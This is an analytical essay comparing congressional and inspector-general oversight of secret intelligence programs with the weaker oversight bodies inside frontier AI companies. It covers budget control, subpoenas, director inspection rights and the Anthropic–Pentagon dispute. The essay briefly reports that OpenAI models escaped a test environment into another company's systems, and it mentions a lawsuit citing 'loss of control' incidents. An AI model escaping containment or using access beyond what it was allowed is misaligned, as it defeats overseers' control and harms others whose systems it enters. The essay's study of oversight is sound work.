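# Oversight of secret government programs and oversight inside private AI companies: which powers carry over

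## How overseers of secret work operate in government and in AI companies

In the United States, reporters and watchdog groups can follow much of what the State Department or the Department of Energy does, but they cannot do the same for an intelligence program, as the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Intelligence Oversight in Congress* (2019) points out. Congress has therefore given the task to a small number of committees and officials. Their work is cleared oversight, the review of secret government work by people with security clearances and legal authority to see it. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, now also keep much of their work secret, and some have set up bodies to check it.

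An overseer needs more than access to be effective. Government overseers can have five other supports: control of money, subpoenas (legally enforceable orders to produce documents or testify), criminal penalties for lying, legal protection from dismissal, and appointment by someone other than the agency they watch. A person inside an AI company might be able to read every document but have none of these supports.

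### Secrecy in government, and who may look behind it

The executive branch classifies information as Confidential if its disclosure could damage national security, Secret if the damage could be serious, and Top Secret if it could be exceptionally grave. A clearance is the government's finding, after a background investigation, that it can trust a person with information up to a given level. To see particular information, a cleared person must also have a "need-to-know", meaning that their work requires it. Compartmentalization splits a secret so that each person sees only the part their work requires, so an analyst with a Top Secret clearance may not know that a program down the corridor exists.

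The rules that keep secrets from spies can also prevent colleagues from learning about mistakes and abuses and objecting to them. Congress did little about this for decades. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight of Intelligence* (2018) describes how the subcommittees nominally responsible for the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) mostly trusted the agencies to regulate themselves. In the 1970s, press reports of domestic spying on opponents of the Vietnam War led to two special investigations, after which Congress created permanent intelligence committees in the Senate in 1976 and the House in 1977.

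Three kinds of overseer matter most for the comparison with companies:

- The intelligence committees may demand any information they need from the intelligence agencies, and they report to their own chambers, largely in closed session.
- An inspector general works inside an agency with a right to see its records, and reports both to the agency's head and to Congress.
- The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a five-seat body within the executive branch, may see classified records of counterterrorism programs and reports to the president and Congress on how those programs affect privacy and civil liberties.

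Members of Congress get access to classified information through their office, without a clearance investigation, though their staff are investigated. The Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 1981 requires intelligence agencies to keep the congressional intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" without waiting to be asked. This duty covers significant planned activities, illegal acts and serious failures.

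Congressional oversight falls short of this in practice. In the Foreign Policy Research Institute essay, a former deputy staff director of the Senate committee recalls that about thirty staff oversaw agencies with tens of thousands of employees, and that the agencies could obstruct them through delay, concealment and even deception. The committees needed some cooperation from the agencies, and they agreed not to ask for the names of individual agents. The 9/11 Commission later called congressional oversight of intelligence "dysfunctional".

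### Why AI companies restrict information

A developer's most valuable secret is usually its model weights, the numbers that determine how a trained model behaves. RAND, a research organization, calls them the "crown jewels" of an AI company. Someone who steals the weights gets what the developer's whole investment in data, computing power and research produced, and can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Source code, training methods and plans for future models are also valuable to thieves.

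AI companies already face this threat. NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, a Reuters report from November 2026, recounts that a federal jury convicted a former Google employee in January of stealing thousands of pages about the company's AI technology on behalf of China. In October the Justice Department charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026) reports that former officials told the House Intelligence Committee in July that American counterintelligence had not kept pace with this kind of spying on private firms.

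Companies have responded with something close to compartmentalization, which OpenAI calls "tenting". An employee needs specific permission to join a project. The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security* reports that while the company was developing its o1 model, only colleagues with that permission could discuss it with the team. SiliconANGLE (2025) describes the practice as walling off code, data and conversations. OpenAI seems to have applied it unevenly. Five people familiar with the company told Reuters that anyone with access to its main code repository could see the details of many unrelated projects, including sensitive ones. OpenAI answered that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict controls, and that the main one does not hold the model weights.

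The closest parallel to a clearance is even more tentative. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 told the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies to offer willing AI companies help with security. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, that help could include "assisting with personnel vetting". Such vetting would help a company decide whom to trust with its secrets, but it would not give anyone the right to inspect them.

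The right to see secret work is the main difference between the two kinds of secrecy. In government, statutes specify who may see classified material, while a company mostly writes its own access rules. The stakes are rising because, as *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) argues, the most advanced AI systems will run first inside the companies that build them, where outsiders have little idea what the systems can do or what work they have been given.

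### The people who check a company from inside

A company's directors lead its internal oversight. They set its priorities and can replace its chief executive. Some developers add a body with power over the board, such as the trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, who can elect some of its directors, or the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI's for-profit company. Safety committees can differ in membership and power despite similar names. OpenAI has one made up of directors, which can review management's decisions. Its staff-level Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations to company leaders, who may also decide without it. Embedded evaluators are outside assessors who work inside the company under an agreement with it.

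Internal auditors are standard in banks and listed companies but rare among frontier developers. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, makes the fullest case for them. An internal audit team examines whether a company's risk management works, and it reports to the board instead of to senior management. Schuett argues that boards need such a team because non-executive directors work part-time and learn about the company from the executives they supervise, who may tell them what they want to hear. A chief risk officer can tell the board how large a risk is, and the head of internal audit can tell it how reliable that assessment is.

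Schuett suggests that auditors in an AI company could check whether safety tests measure what they should, especially where the people who built a model also test it. They could attend meetings and interview staff to see whether a promise to pause development is more than a formality. They could also receive complaints from whistleblowers without the information leaving the company.

He concedes that audits slow things down, that few people know both auditing and AI, and that senior managers can find informal ways to influence the auditors. He thinks the benefits outweigh these drawbacks, and that regulation will eventually be needed because companies should not assess themselves. Informal influence looks like the most serious drawback, and the CIA's history supports this concern. The agency had its own inspector general for decades, but its director chose him. After the Iran-Contra scandal,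 Congress concluded that the agency was not inclined to police itself, and a 1989 law gave the appointment to the president, subject to Senate confirmation.

Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) point out in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* that auditors give better assurance when they can examine logs, code and test results, but that each additional person with this access increases the risk of theft. They suggest tiers of access and "clean rooms", controlled settings where auditors can inspect sensitive material. They also favor a permanent head of audit inside the company who brings in outside specialists, partly because this makes it easier to vary how much each person sees.

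### How much of this the companies have written down

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI looked for such arrangements in the safety frameworks of twelve AI companies. These are published policies that describe how a company identifies and manages catastrophic risks. The researchers scored each company from 0% (no mention) to 100% on 65 weighted criteria, which they based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. At least two other researchers reviewed the scores. The study first appeared in December 2025, and the figures below are from its 2026 revision.

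Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The median for risk governance, the part that covers oversight, was 20%.

| Form of oversight | Companies with low scores | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Internal audit | 7 of 12 at 0%, including OpenAI, Meta and Amazon | Microsoft, 50% |
| Executive risk officer | 8 of 12 at 0% | Anthropic, 75% |
| Board risk committee | 9 of 12 at 10% or below | OpenAI and Naver, 90% |
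| Oversight body in addition to the board | 10 of 12 at 0% | Anthropic, 75% |
| Promise not to interfere with outside evaluators' reports | 12 of 12 at 0% | None |

These scores rate documents, so a company with good internal practice and a thin policy would do badly. OpenAI's 90% for a board committee shows that it wrote down the committee's powers, not that the committee has used them. Practice can also fall short of policy. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released its Grok 4 model without the accompanying safety documentation, although its framework had promised to share evaluation results. They also assessed Anthropic's policy of May 2025, which the company replaced in February 2026. SaferAI had helped to write the framework of one high scorer, G42. Even so, the zeros for internal audit are hard to dismiss, because a company with an independent audit team would have little reason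 to leave it out of a document meant to reassure the public.

### Internal and external overseers

All the company-side overseers described so far are internal. Their powers come from the company's charter, its policies or a contract, and the company or its owners can usually change those. This is also true of embedded evaluators because they enter by agreement, even though another organization pays them. OpenAI announced agreements with four such groups in November 2026. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reported that in many cases the company approves the team members and chooses which staff they may speak to.

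External overseers, such as Congress, regulators, state attorneys general and courts, are outside the company and have legal power over it. California's attorney general sued OpenAI the same month, alleging some 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI can contest that suit, but it cannot end it by declining to renew an agreement. But external overseers often act after the damage is done, while someone inside the company might have seen the problem coming.

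Inspectors general work inside the agency they oversee, close to the evidence, but their powers come from a statute that the agency cannot amend. Internal overseers at AI companies generally do not have such statutory powers.

### Four steps, and the supports behind them

An overseer of secret work has to learn that something exists, obtain the evidence, change what the organization does, and keep their job afterwards. They need different kinds of support at each step.

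Learning that a secret program exists is hard because nobody can request a document they have never heard of. The duty to inform Congress helps, and penalties for lying give officials a reason to answer truthfully when a committee asks. Congress also authorizes specific intelligence activities instead of giving each agency a general permission, so a program that needs funds should appear in a request. Outsiders have no comparable way to learn about work inside an AI company. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* describes two incidents that OpenAI reported in July 2026, involving models that the public had never had access to. In one of them, models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, and the public learned of OpenAI's part in it from OpenAI itself.

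A congressional committee can subpoena evidence, and penalties for lying make testimony more credible. A company's internal overseers depend largely on access that someone has agreed to give them.

Control over money matters most when overseers want to change what an organization does. The former Senate staffer writes that when the intelligence committees express strong reservations about a covert operation, the executive almost always drops or greatly modifies it, and that the power to withhold funds ultimately backs their objections. This is an insider's judgment rather than a count of cases, but it fits how the law works. Inspectors general and the privacy board can't withhold funds, so they can only make recommendations and hope that Congress or the president acts. Reuters reported that OpenAI employees raised security concerns with top executives and the board over several years, and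 that some concluded management cared more about keeping pace with competitors. OpenAI says it invests heavily in security. Whoever is right, the directors had heard the warnings, so a lack of information can't fully explain any failure to act on them.

Whether overseers keep their jobs depends on their protection from dismissal and on who appointed them. Both also affect the earlier steps, since an overseer who expects to be fired for asking a question may never ask it.

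The table lists each support and its usual status inside a company. The company entries are claims to be tested. The government entries describe how the law is designed to work, though presidents and agencies do not always follow it.

| Support | Step it mainly serves | Form in the US government | Usual position inside an AI company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of money | Learning that a program exists; changing it | Agencies may not spend without appropriations, the laws by which Congress provides money | Management plans and spends the budget; the board may approve it; other overseers have no say |
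| Subpoena | Obtaining evidence | Committees can order documents and testimony, and can ask courts to enforce the order | Overseers see what the charter, company policy or a contract allows |
| Penalties for lying | Learning that a program exists; obtaining evidence | Knowingly false statements to Congress or federal investigators can be crimes | Discipline or breach of contract, unless the falsehood also reaches investors or the government |
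| Protection from dismissal | Keeping one's post | Statutes limit or slow the removal of some officials, though presidents contest this | Those who elect directors can usually remove them; managers can dismiss staff; evaluators' contracts can lapse |
| Independent appointment | Keeping one's post; willingness to take the other steps | Voters choose members of Congress; the president appoints many inspectors general with Senate consent | Founders, investors or managers choose most overseers, with exceptions such as Anthropic's trust |

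Directors are the least typical of the company overseers. Corporate law generally lets them inspect the company's records, and a board can dismiss the chief executive, whereas an inspector general cannot order an agency to do anything. But a board may be unable to enforce a dismissal. OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, the chief executive, in November 2023, reportedly because members felt he had withheld information from them. He returned within days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

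## Control of the budget

Control of money is the only one of the five supports that lets an overseer stop a program rather than just object to it. Congress has this power over secret programs, although the committees that know the programs best have only part of it. Overseers inside AI companies rarely have any of it.

### How Congress pays for a secret program

Congress funds intelligence in two steps, authorization and then appropriation, each of which requires its own law. The intelligence committees examine an agency's plans and propose the authorization law, which permits the agency's activities and sets the sums it may receive. The defense subcommittees of the House and Senate appropriations committees handle the intelligence part of appropriation, because most intelligence spending is in the defense budget.

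The published authorization act contains little detail. The committees put their real instructions in a classified annex, which most members of Congress never see. Ross, a former Senate adviser, writes in *At a Crossroads, Part II* (2018) that the annex is technically not law but that the agencies treat it as law. The Cipher Brief's *How We Got SSCI with a Little Help from CIA* recounts that in 1976 the CIA feared annual authorizations would expose its budget, so its director, George H. W. Bush, suggested that the new Senate intelligence committee send its budget recommendations to the appropriators in a classified letter.

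A statute backs up the two steps. Section 504 of the National Security Act, which appears in the US Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense* as section 3094, lets an intelligence agency spend appropriated money on an activity only if Congress "specifically authorized" it. In the usual case, this means that the agency named the activity and the amount in a formal budget request, and that Congress then both authorized and appropriated the funds. There are two main exceptions:

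- The CIA may draw on a contingency reserve once its director has notified the intelligence and appropriations committees.
- An agency may move money to a higher-priority activity if it notifies the same committees and the move meets an emergent need, improves a program or saves money. Before 2010 the agency had to show an unforeseen requirement, which was a harder test.

An agency may not use its funds for an activity that Congress has refused to fund. Since 1991 it has also had to report to the committees any activity it pays for with money Congress did not appropriate. Congress added that rule after the Iran-Contra scandal, in which officials used the proceeds of arms sales to support rebels in Nicaragua.

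Congress can also hold back part of a program's money until the agency delivers a report. If it withholds a quarter of the money for a $400 million program, the agency can start work with $300 million but has a strong reason to finish the report. An agency is more likely to believe this threat than a threat of cancellation because it is milder. Similarly, since the Hughes-Ryan amendment of 1974, agencies have not been allowed to spend money on a covert action until the president formally finds that it is important to national security. Conditions on individual secret programs would normally appear in the classified annex, so outsiders cannot tell how often Congress imposes them or how well they work.

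### A satellite program that survived two votes

*The Roots of Weak Congressional Intelligence Oversight*, by the political scientist Amy Zegart, gives a rare public account of a fight over a secret program's funding. In 2004 Senator John D. Rockefeller IV, the vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, told the Senate that he strenuously objected to a classified program. The New York Times reported that it was a satellite system whose cost had grown from $5 billion to $9.5 billion, and which could take photographs only in daylight and clear weather. The committee had voted twice to cancel it, with bipartisan support, but the appropriators overruled the committee and kept funding the program.

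The statutory bar did not help, because it depends on what Congress as a whole enacts, not on how one committee votes. The authorization step can also become a formality. *Intelligence Authorization Legislation* (Best 2009) found that Congress had passed no annual intelligence authorization act since the one for fiscal year 2005. Defense appropriations acts instead authorized the activities in a single sentence. This satisfied the statute but left the intelligence committees with much less bargaining power. Congress passed an authorization act again for fiscal year 2010.

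The committee's objections eventually had some effect. A congressional staffer told Zegart in 2009 that the Senate had objected to three satellite programs over the previous five years. Two had ended by then, though the staffer thought all three had been funded for too long.

### Why the intelligence committees are weak on money

Zegart interviewed more than eighty intelligence officials, legislators and staff, and concluded that the committees' two main weaknesses are limited budgetary power and limited expertise. She blames Congress for both.

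Appropriators make the final decisions on intelligence spending but have little time to review it. In fiscal year 2010, the Senate's defense subcommittee had seven professional staff for a budget of $636 billion, or about $91 billion per staff member, compared with a median of about $25 billion across the Senate's appropriations subcommittees. Senator Kit Bond, a vice chairman of the intelligence committee, said the subcommittee usually took "about twenty minutes" to go through the whole intelligence bill. Agencies took advantage of this. Lee Hamilton, who once chaired the House Intelligence Committee, testified that they continually bypassed the committee and asked the appropriators for money directly. In most policy areas, a legislator can object to this in public, but secrecy makes that difficult in intelligence.

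Only two of the 535 members of Congress in 2009–2010 had ever worked in an intelligence agency. Members also had little time to learn on the job. Between 1975 and 2008, 5% of House Intelligence Committee members served for ten years or more, compared with 32% on the House Armed Services Committee. The House limits how long members can serve on its intelligence committee, and the Senate did so for almost thirty years. In 2005 the House Intelligence Committee held 23 hearings, while the Foreign Affairs Committee held 104. Zegart argues that voters do not reward work they cannot see, and that appropriators protect their own power over spending. The Senate voted 73 to 24 against giving its intelligence committee power over appropriations, and all but one of the appropriators who voted opposed it.

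The Congressional Research Service reports that some people instead see the division of work among committees as a strength, because more members of Congress learn about secret programs and no small group has too much power. They also point to reforms such as a 2007 agreement, which lets Senate intelligence staff who work for a senator on both committees attend the appropriators' hearings and comment on the intelligence bill before a vote, but Bond called the agreement weak. Zegart concedes that counts of hearings miss informal contact, and that officials sometimes drop a plan because they expect trouble from Congress.

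That last point may explain why the former Senate staffer quoted earlier was much more positive. He was describing covert operations, which need the president's personal approval and can embarrass him. A satellite program, by contrast, has contractors, years of sunk costs and supporters on the appropriations committees. Zegart's figures are old, but Ross found a similar imbalance in 2018, when the House committee had $3.8 million a year to oversee agencies that spent over $70 billion. The power of the purse seems to work well as a threat and when the intelligence and appropriations committees agree, but an intelligence committee acting alone can lose.

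### Who can stop money inside a company

A company has no equivalent of the two-step process, but several groups can cut off funds.

| Who | What they can stop | Main limit on this power |
|---|---|---|
| Management | Any project, by cutting its staff, budget or computing time | Managers often proposed the project themselves |
| Board | The annual budget, large contracts and new share issues | Directors depend on managers for information |
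| Investors | New capital | They have little hold on money they have already paid in |
| Lenders | New loans, and existing ones if the company breaks their terms | They care mainly about repayment |
| Customers | Their own payments | They can't see internal work, and few are large enough to matter alone |

Internal auditors, safety committees and embedded evaluators do not appear in the table. A safety committee made up of directors can raise concerns when the board votes on a budget, but it usually has no separate power to block spending. Staff overseers have even less power because managers or directors set their budget, and they are more often controlled through funding than able to use it as a means of oversight. Even a board with full authority may hesitate to refuse a budget, since OpenAI's directors found in November 2023 that a decision against management can be hard to enforce.

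Customers have little leverage at the largest developers. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* reports that no customer provided more than 10% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and that the five largest together provided about 25%. Losing one of them would reduce revenue but would not stop a research program.

### When investors side with the overseer

Investors have the most leverage just before they invest. Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June 2026, according to The Tribune's *Anthropics IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit*. It still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments and made an operating profit of about $1 billion in the second quarter. A company in this position can ignore an unhappy investor for a long time. In November it raised another $81.3 billion by listing its shares,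 as Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports. The new shareholders can sell, which lowers the share price, but they can't outvote the seven co-founders, who hold 50.1% of the vote according to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing*.

Investors' interests match an overseer's when a risk threatens the value of the company. Shareholders lose money if someone steals the model weights, or if managers hide a serious incident that later leads to lawsuits, so they benefit from an overseer who warns of such things.

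Shareholders' interests diverge from the public's when other people would bear most of the harm. Suppose that delaying a model would cost a developer $2 billion and remove a 1% chance of an accident that would do $500 billion of damage. On average the delay would save society $5 billion, so it is worth the cost. But if the company could lose at most $100 billion in an accident, the delay would save shareholders only $1 billion on average, and they would do better to refuse it even if they knew the exact risk. These figures are invented, but in any large catastrophe the total damage would exceed the company's own loss.

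Competition also makes investors less patient. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator thezvi interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic plans to use AI to improve its own AI and will lose to rivals if it fails to do so. An investor who buys shares on that basis has little reason to support an overseer who wants to slow the work down.

### The government as a customer

A government's nearest equivalent to an appropriations power over a private AI developer is refusing to buy from it. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Defense Department gave Anthropic a two-year agreement in July 2025 worth up to $200 million, or an average of at most $100 million a year. The table compares that annual sum with Anthropic's much larger revenue. The revenue figures come from Financial Express for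 2025, The Tribune for the second quarter of 2026 and thezvi for the third. The quarterly figures are multiplied by four to give an annual rate.

| Source of the money | Annual rate | Share that the buyer or Congress could withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's revenue, 2025 | $4.59 billion | 2.2% |
| Anthropic's revenue, second quarter of 2026 | $46.4 billion | 0.22% |
| Anthropic's revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $67.2 billion | 0.15% |
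| An intelligence agency's appropriations | Its whole budget | About 100% |

Anthropic had other government business, so it could lose more than the award. Still, by 2026 a threat to cancel the award alone would have meant little. The Pentagon found a much stronger threat, which relied on the other companies it buys from.

The dispute began over contract terms. Anthropic already let the military use Claude, its AI model, for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department demanded a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that existing law did not account for the surveillance that AI makes possible.

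On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department's partners, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide its services. Anthropic refused. President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it, including work unrelated to defense. He also designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws.

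The courts have disagreed about whether this was legal. In August Judge Rita Lin ruled in California that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticizing its views. She noted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier, but found no real evidence that Anthropic would sabotage its models. She struck down one designation and blocked both the government-wide ban and the order to contractors. In September, however, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation two to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse military tasks, and that the law did not require the company to have a bad motive. The ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own work and the work contractors do for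 it, but does not cover the rest of the government.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case in October, and the government opposed the request in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to grant the rehearing because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

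Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), but no court has established that figure. The company's revenue rose from about $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $11.6 billion in the second, though Lin had limited the government's measures in late March. The pressure was costly enough that Anthropic fought it in court, but it didn't make the company accept the clause.

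The purpose of a buyer's pressure matters to oversight as much as its strength. The Pentagon used its buying power to remove the restrictions Anthropic had placed on its own product, not to seek better access to the company's internal work. Another administration could use the same power to demand inspections or stronger safeguards. But a buyer pursues its own needs, and the military's need for a tool without restrictions can conflict with a safety overseer's aims.

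### Computing power as a budget

It may be better for an internal overseer to control computing power than money. Training an advanced model takes a great deal of computing power, which is a developer's largest expense. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* puts Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs at $8.95 billion for the first half of 2026, or 55% of revenue. The article also reports that Anthropic delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns, which shows that a developer can hold back a training run when it wants to. No developer is publicly known to have given that decision to an internal overseer.

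Such a veto could borrow from the rules Congress uses. The company would set a threshold, and the engineers who run its computers would not start any training run above it without the overseer's approval. Each request would state the run's purpose and how much computing it needs. The overseer could approve part of that amount and release the rest after receiving a safety report. Researchers would have to notify the overseer before moving computing time from an approved run to another, and usage logs would show whether they had.

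Unlike an ordinary budget cut, this would let the company use the withheld computing power to serve paying customers while it waited, so expensive chips need not sit idle. The company would mainly lose time against competitors, though that loss could still be large. Anthropic has agreed to spend up to $807 billion on computing over the coming decade, according to a New York Times count cited by The Indian Express, and a company with such commitments will be under pressure to release new models.

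The satellite case suggests how the veto would most likely fail. Intelligence officials who lost in one committee went to another that had more power and less time. Researchers could likewise appeal an overseer's refusal to the chief executive, so the veto would need to bind senior managers too. The overseer would also need enough technical knowledge to notice when a team had split one large training run into several small ones. A limit on training would not cover everything that matters, since a company can give an existing model more freedom or more sensitive work without starting a new run.

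## Power to compel documents and testimony

An overseer who can withhold money or computing power still has to find out how an organization used what it already had. Asking is usually enough. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Subpoenas* reports that executive officials comply with most requests from Congress. The power to compel documents and testimony matters when someone refuses, and it also strengthens ordinary requests, because the recipients know that a refusal could end in court.

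### From a subpoena to a prosecution

A congressional committee normally starts by requesting information in a letter. If the answers are incomplete, it can issue a subpoena for documents or testimony. Committee rules determine whether the chair can do this alone. The recipient must comply unless they have a valid legal reason not to. For officials, the usual reason is executive privilege, the president's claim that some internal communications may be kept secret from Congress.

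If the recipient still refuses, the committee can seek a criminal penalty:

1. The committee reports the refusal to the full House or Senate.
2. The chamber votes to hold the person in contempt of Congress. Willful refusal is a misdemeanor that carries a fine and up to a year in prison.
3. The chamber's presiding officer sends the case to a US attorney, a federal prosecutor.
4. The Justice Department, which employs that prosecutor, decides whether to take the case to a grand jury.
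5. If the grand jury indicts, a court tries the case.

Most contempt cases against executive officials stop at the Justice Department. The statute describes taking a case to the grand jury as the prosecutor's "duty," but the department maintains that it has a choice. The dispute goes back to 1982, when the House held Anne Burford, the head of the Environmental Protection Agency, in contempt for following President Reagan's orders to withhold enforcement files. The prosecutor did not act, and the committees saw the files only after a compromise. Department lawyers then concluded that the contempt law could not constitutionally apply to an official who asserts the president's claim of privilege. Between 2008 and early 2019, the House held four current or former executive officials in contempt, and the department prosecuted none of them.

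The department's choice also affects people outside government. Juries convicted two former advisers to Donald Trump, Steve Bannon in 2022 and Peter Navarro in 2023, of defying subpoenas about the January 6 attack on the Capitol. Each served four months in prison. After Trump returned to office, the department stopped defending the convictions.

A conviction punishes the witness but may never produce the documents. A chamber can also ask a federal court to order compliance, but this is slow. In 2007 Harriet Miers, a former White House counsel, defied a House subpoena about the dismissal of several US attorneys. A judge rejected the claim that she did not have to appear at all, but the case went to appeal, and the two sides settled almost two years after the first subpoena, when a new president was in office. House subpoenas also expire with each Congress, every two years, so an official may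 be able to delay until the subpoena lapses.

Each chamber also has an "inherent" power to detain a defiant witness itself, but neither has used it since the 1930s. The Congressional Research Service lists possible reforms, such as faster court procedures, an independent office to prosecute contempt, and an automatic funding cut after a contempt vote. The funding cut looks most promising for secret programs because Congress would not have to wait for a prosecutor or a judge. However, it would probably face a constitutional challenge, and a president would have strong reasons to veto it.

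### How an inspector general gets records

Inspectors general rarely need subpoenas inside their own agencies. The Inspector General Act of 1978 and the CIA's separate 1989 law give them a direct right to agency records, and CIA employees and contractors who refuse to cooperate with an investigation can lose their jobs or contracts. Inspectors general use subpoenas, which a federal court can enforce, for outsiders such as a supplier that keeps its own files. Most can subpoena only documents, so a retired official can usually decline an interview.

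Agencies have sometimes resisted. Starting in 2010, the FBI withheld some wiretap and grand jury material from the Justice Department's inspector general, arguing that other secrecy laws took precedence. The department's lawyers largely agreed with the FBI in 2015, but Congress passed a law the next year to strengthen access for inspectors general.

Some agency heads can halt an inspector general's inquiry. The CIA's director may prohibit an audit or investigation to protect vital national security interests, but must send the reasons to the intelligence committees within seven days. The attorney general and the secretaries of defense, homeland security and the treasury have similar powers. Attorney General Janet Reno used hers in 1998 to delay the publication of an inspector general's report for about six months.

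The agency's head can stop an inspector general's inquiry, which is a real weakness in the inspector general's position. But Congress learns from the notice that the inquiry existed and that the agency's head stopped it. A manager who ends an internal inquiry at an AI company doesn't normally have to tell anyone outside the company.

### The Senate's study of CIA detention

The Senate Intelligence Committee's study of the CIA's detention and interrogation program shows that a committee can learn a lot without a subpoena, but that this approach has drawbacks. The committee voted to begin the study in March 2009, after looking into the CIA's destruction of interrogation videotapes. Although the committee had a legal right to the agency's information, it had to negotiate over how its staff would see the files.

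Leon Panetta, the CIA's director, wanted the Senate committee's staff to read the agency's documents in a building the agency controlled in Virginia. Senator Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the committee, agreed on the condition that the staff have their own computer drive, which CIA employees could access only for technical maintenance. CIA contractors screened documents before the staff received them. The agency eventually supplied more than six million pages without an index, and the staff had to ask for a search tool.

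The committee still did not see everything. Feinstein told the Senate in March 2014 that in 2010 the CIA had removed more than 900 documents or pages it had already provided. She said the agency first denied this, then blamed its contractors, and then said the White House had ordered it, which the White House denied. According to the study's published summary, the White House withheld about 9,400 other documents while it considered whether to claim executive privilege. The committee asked for them in writing three times in 2013 and received no answer, so the White House kept them without having to defend a claim of privilege.

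The committee also conducted no interviews of its own with CIA officials. The Justice Department had widened a criminal investigation into the interrogations in August 2009, and the agency would not require employees to give interviews while they might face charges. The committee's Republicans withdrew from the study soon afterwards and later criticized it for relying on documents. The staff partly made up for the lack of interviews by using records of those the CIA's inspector general had conducted years earlier.

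In January 2014 John Brennan, then the CIA's director, told Feinstein that agency employees had searched the committee's drive. They wanted to know how the Senate staff had obtained an internal CIA review. Feinstein said the review supported some of the findings that the agency was officially disputing. The CIA's acting general counsel had asked the Justice Department to consider whether the Senate staff had broken the law. The CIA's inspector general found that five agency employees had improperly gained access to the drive, and Brennan apologized. The Justice Department prosecuted nobody on either side, and a panel that Brennan appointed later recommended no punishment for the five employees.

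The committee published a summary of more than 500 pages in December 2014. It contained detailed evidence that the CIA had misled the White House, Congress and the public about the program, although the agency disputed parts of it. The full study, about 6,700 pages long, stayed classified.

A subpoena might not have worked better. The statute that lets the Senate sue to enforce its subpoenas excludes executive officials who assert a governmental privilege, and the Justice Department would have decided whether to prosecute anyone who defied the subpoena. The CIA also owned the network its overseers worked on, so it could remove files and look at what they had found. Directors and evaluators who read an AI developer's logs on the developer's systems face the same risk, unless they can keep copies elsewhere.

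### What a director can inspect

Anthropic and OpenAI are Delaware corporations, so the strongest right of access inside either company comes from section 220(d) of Delaware's corporation law. It lets any director examine the company's books and records for a purpose reasonably related to the director's position. If the company refuses, the director can sue in the Court of Chancery, the state's business court, which handles such cases in a shortened procedure. The company must prove that the director's purpose is improper. The court can order the company to open any of its records and can set conditions such as confidentiality.

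A director's right to company information has one advantage over a congressional subpoena, which is that no prosecutor can block the case before it reaches a judge. The right is also broad. In *Kalisman v. Friedman* (2013), the court ruled that a hotel company could not use attorney-client privilege to keep legal advice from one of its own directors, except in limited situations. One exception applies when the director and the company have become adversaries and the director knows it, so a director investigating management could lose access to some legal advice just as the dispute becomes serious.

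The right covers only records, and inspecting them can miss a great deal. A director cannot use it to question anyone under oath or compel a former employee to answer questions. It does not bind suppliers, such as a cloud provider that holds its own logs of what a developer's models did. It also does not help when nobody made a record.

A board acting together can also order employees to cooperate and can hire lawyers to investigate, as OpenAI's did after Sam Altman's dismissal and return in 2023. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, including former directors. People who had left the company could have refused to take part. The firm concluded that the old board had acted within its authority, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. OpenAI published a summary in March 2024 and kept the full report private.

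Other internal overseers have much less power to compel documents by default. Anthropic's trustees elect directors through a special class of shares, and a shareholder's right of inspection is narrower than a director's. Shareholders must show a proper purpose, and in 2025 Delaware limited what they can usually obtain to formal records such as minutes and board materials. Safety staff have no general right to their employer's files, so their access depends on their permissions, and embedded evaluators' access depends on their contracts.

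### What outsiders can compel

External overseers are in a stronger position against a company than against a government agency. Garvey (2021), a lawyer at the Congressional Research Service, told a House subcommittee that subpoenas bind members of the public as well as officials. A company cannot plead executive privilege, and the Supreme Court has long held that corporations have no right to withhold documents on the grounds of self-incrimination. Companies can still protect legal advice and argue that a demand is too broad.

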